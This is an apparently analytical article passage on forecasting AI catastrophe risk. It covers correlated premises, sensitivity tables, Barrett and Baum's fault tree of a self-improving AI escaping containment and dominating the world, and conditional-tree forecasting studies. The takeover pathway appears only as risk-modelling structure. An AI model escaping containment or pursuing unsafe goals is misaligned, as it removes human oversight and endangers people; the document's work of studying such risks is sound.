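| Independent premises | 13.0% | 12.6% | 3.9% |
| Competition favours all four premises | 33.2% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
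| Highest possible | 60% | 22% | 18% |

Raising the joint probability from 13% to 33% increases the risk by only four percentage points, from 12.6% to 16.6%. The increase is small because the risk is already 10% when the four premises do not all hold.

Setting the 10% to zero changes the result much more. With independent premises, the risk falls from 12.6% to 3.9%, a drop of almost nine percentage points. Treating the product of the premises as the whole risk implicitly sets the 10% to zero. In this example, the resulting error is more than twice as large as the error from ignoring the common cause.

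Correlation also seems to matter more once the 10% is gone. The risk in the last column is always 30% of the joint probability, so multiplying the joint probability by two and a half does the same to the risk. Two people can therefore agree on how the premises are correlated and still disagree about how much the correlation matters, because they disagree about how dangerous the other futures are.

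### Drawing the routes as a fault tree

Giving the other 15 patterns the same 10% is crude. One way to improve on it is a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate in the tree means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one item below it is enough.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains such a tree for AI that repeatedly improves itself and becomes able to dominate the world. Near the top is an AND gate with six conditions. Superintelligence of this kind must be possible, someone must build the AI that starts the process, and attempts to contain it must fail. People must also fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from causing harm.

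Several conditions have OR gates beneath them, so this is not simply another list to multiply. For example, the AI might have a new design or copy a human brain, and a branch labelled "other" covers designs nobody has thought of. Fast and slow takeoffs are also alternatives, so neither is a premise of the catastrophe as a whole. A multipolar story that specifies a slow takeoff follows one branch of the tree.

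Barrett and Baum sometimes didn't know whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, developers might build four kinds of safety measure into an AI before it starts improving itself. If any one measure would be enough, safety fails only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, safety fails when any one does. Barrett and Baum marked such places "AND/OR?" and suggested that a forecaster could give each possibility a probability.

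They assigned no numbers, so the 30% used here is only illustrative. Suppose each of the four measures has an independent 30% chance of failing. If safety fails only when all four fail, the chance is less than 1%. If one failure is enough, it is 76%. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should put the chance at about 38%. Refining the 30% would be a waste of effort before settling which case applies.

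The tree also leaves out futures in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost their influence, which is the outcome *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about. These futures don't count because Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't in itself a catastrophe.

The engineers' experience with fault trees is relevant to the argument over the multiple-stage fallacy. In 1978 the Risk Assessment Review Group, a panel that examined the Reactor Safety Study, rejected the claim that fault trees are fundamentally flawed, reasoning that the method is "just an implementation of logic". It blamed the problems on the study's data, statistics and modelling of the reactor. The panel thought the study was useful for comparing kinds of accident, but warned against relying uncritically on its absolute probabilities. That warning applies more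 strongly to forecasts about AI, which have far less data behind them.

### Dropping one premise at a time

A forecaster can test a list of premises by removing one and recalculating. The table shows the probability that all the remaining premises hold.

| Premise dropped | Independent premises | Competition favours all four | Slow takeoff makes weak regulation less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 33% | 9% |
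| Many owners | 22% | 38% | 14% |
| Independent goals | 22% | 38% | 14% |
| Weak regulation | 22% | 38% | 22% |
| Slow takeoff | 22% | 38% | 22% |

With a strong common cause, dropping a premise makes little difference to the story's probability, because the fourth premise is usually true when the other three are. In the right-hand column, weak regulation and slow takeoff matter most because they conflict. A story that needs only one of them is two and a half times as likely as one that needs both.

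This test shows which premises make a story improbable, but not which ones make the world dangerous, because that depends on the risk under each combination of true and false premises. Suppose the number of owners and the speed of takeoff don't directly affect the risk, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% if AI is misaligned and regulation is weak, 10% if AI is misaligned but regulation is strong, and 3% if AI isn't misaligned. With the original common cause, the total risk is 16.2%. Guaranteeing strong regulation would cut it to 7.2%, and preventing misalignment would cut it to 3%.

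If a forecaster learns that one owner will dominate, the estimated risk falls from 16.2% to 9.2%. Ownership has no direct effect in this model, but a single dominant owner is evidence that competition is weak. If a government instead forced all the AI companies to merge and everything else stayed the same, including competition with other countries, the risk would still be 16.2%. Ending the competition would reduce it to 6.9%. A premise can therefore help predict the risk even when changing it through policy would not reduce the risk.

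### Asking forecasters for conditional trees

Another way to learn which premises matter is to ask forecasters how each one would change their estimate of the outcome. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested this approach at the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI or existential risk, about events that would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight highly skilled forecasters how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

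They ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. An event must be reasonably likely and important to score well. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 12%. An event with a 1% chance of happening that would raise this to 60% changes the estimate by only about one percentage point on average. An event with a 50% chance, whose outcome would move the estimate to either 18% or 6%, changes it by six points.

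The most informative question was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people responding ineffectively. Another high-scoring question was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites. Answering even the most informative question would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, so no single premise came close to settling the matter for them.

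The study was small, and the forecasters spent no more than a minute on some questions. McCaslin and colleagues also didn't require the events to cause the outcome, so an event may score high because it is a warning sign, like the dominant owner above.

Conditional trees do make it easy to catch an overall estimate that is inconsistent with the conditional ones. The overall estimate must lie between the estimate if an event happens and the estimate if it doesn't, so a forecaster who puts the risk at 12% overall, 20% if takeoff is slow and 15% if it is fast has made a mistake.

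### Checking an estimate

A reader who meets an estimate based on multiplied premises can check it in six steps.

1. State the outcome precisely and ask whether it needs every premise. Remove any premise that only adds detail or makes the outcome somewhat worse.
2. Find out whether each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. If none does, work out the highest and lowest joint probabilities that logic allows.
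3. Look for a common cause, and estimate each premise with and without it. The weighted average of the two figures should match the premise's overall probability. Then look for premises that make each other less likely.
4. Estimate the chance of the outcome if at least one premise fails, and include it in the total risk.
5. Keep the author's list of premises but replace the probabilities with your own, as *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests. This separates disagreements about the numbers from disagreements about the structure.
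6. Change one number at a time, then try a different structure. If two reasonable models give 4% and 17%, report both. They may still agree on which premise is most worth changing, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement can matter more for decisions than an exact figure.
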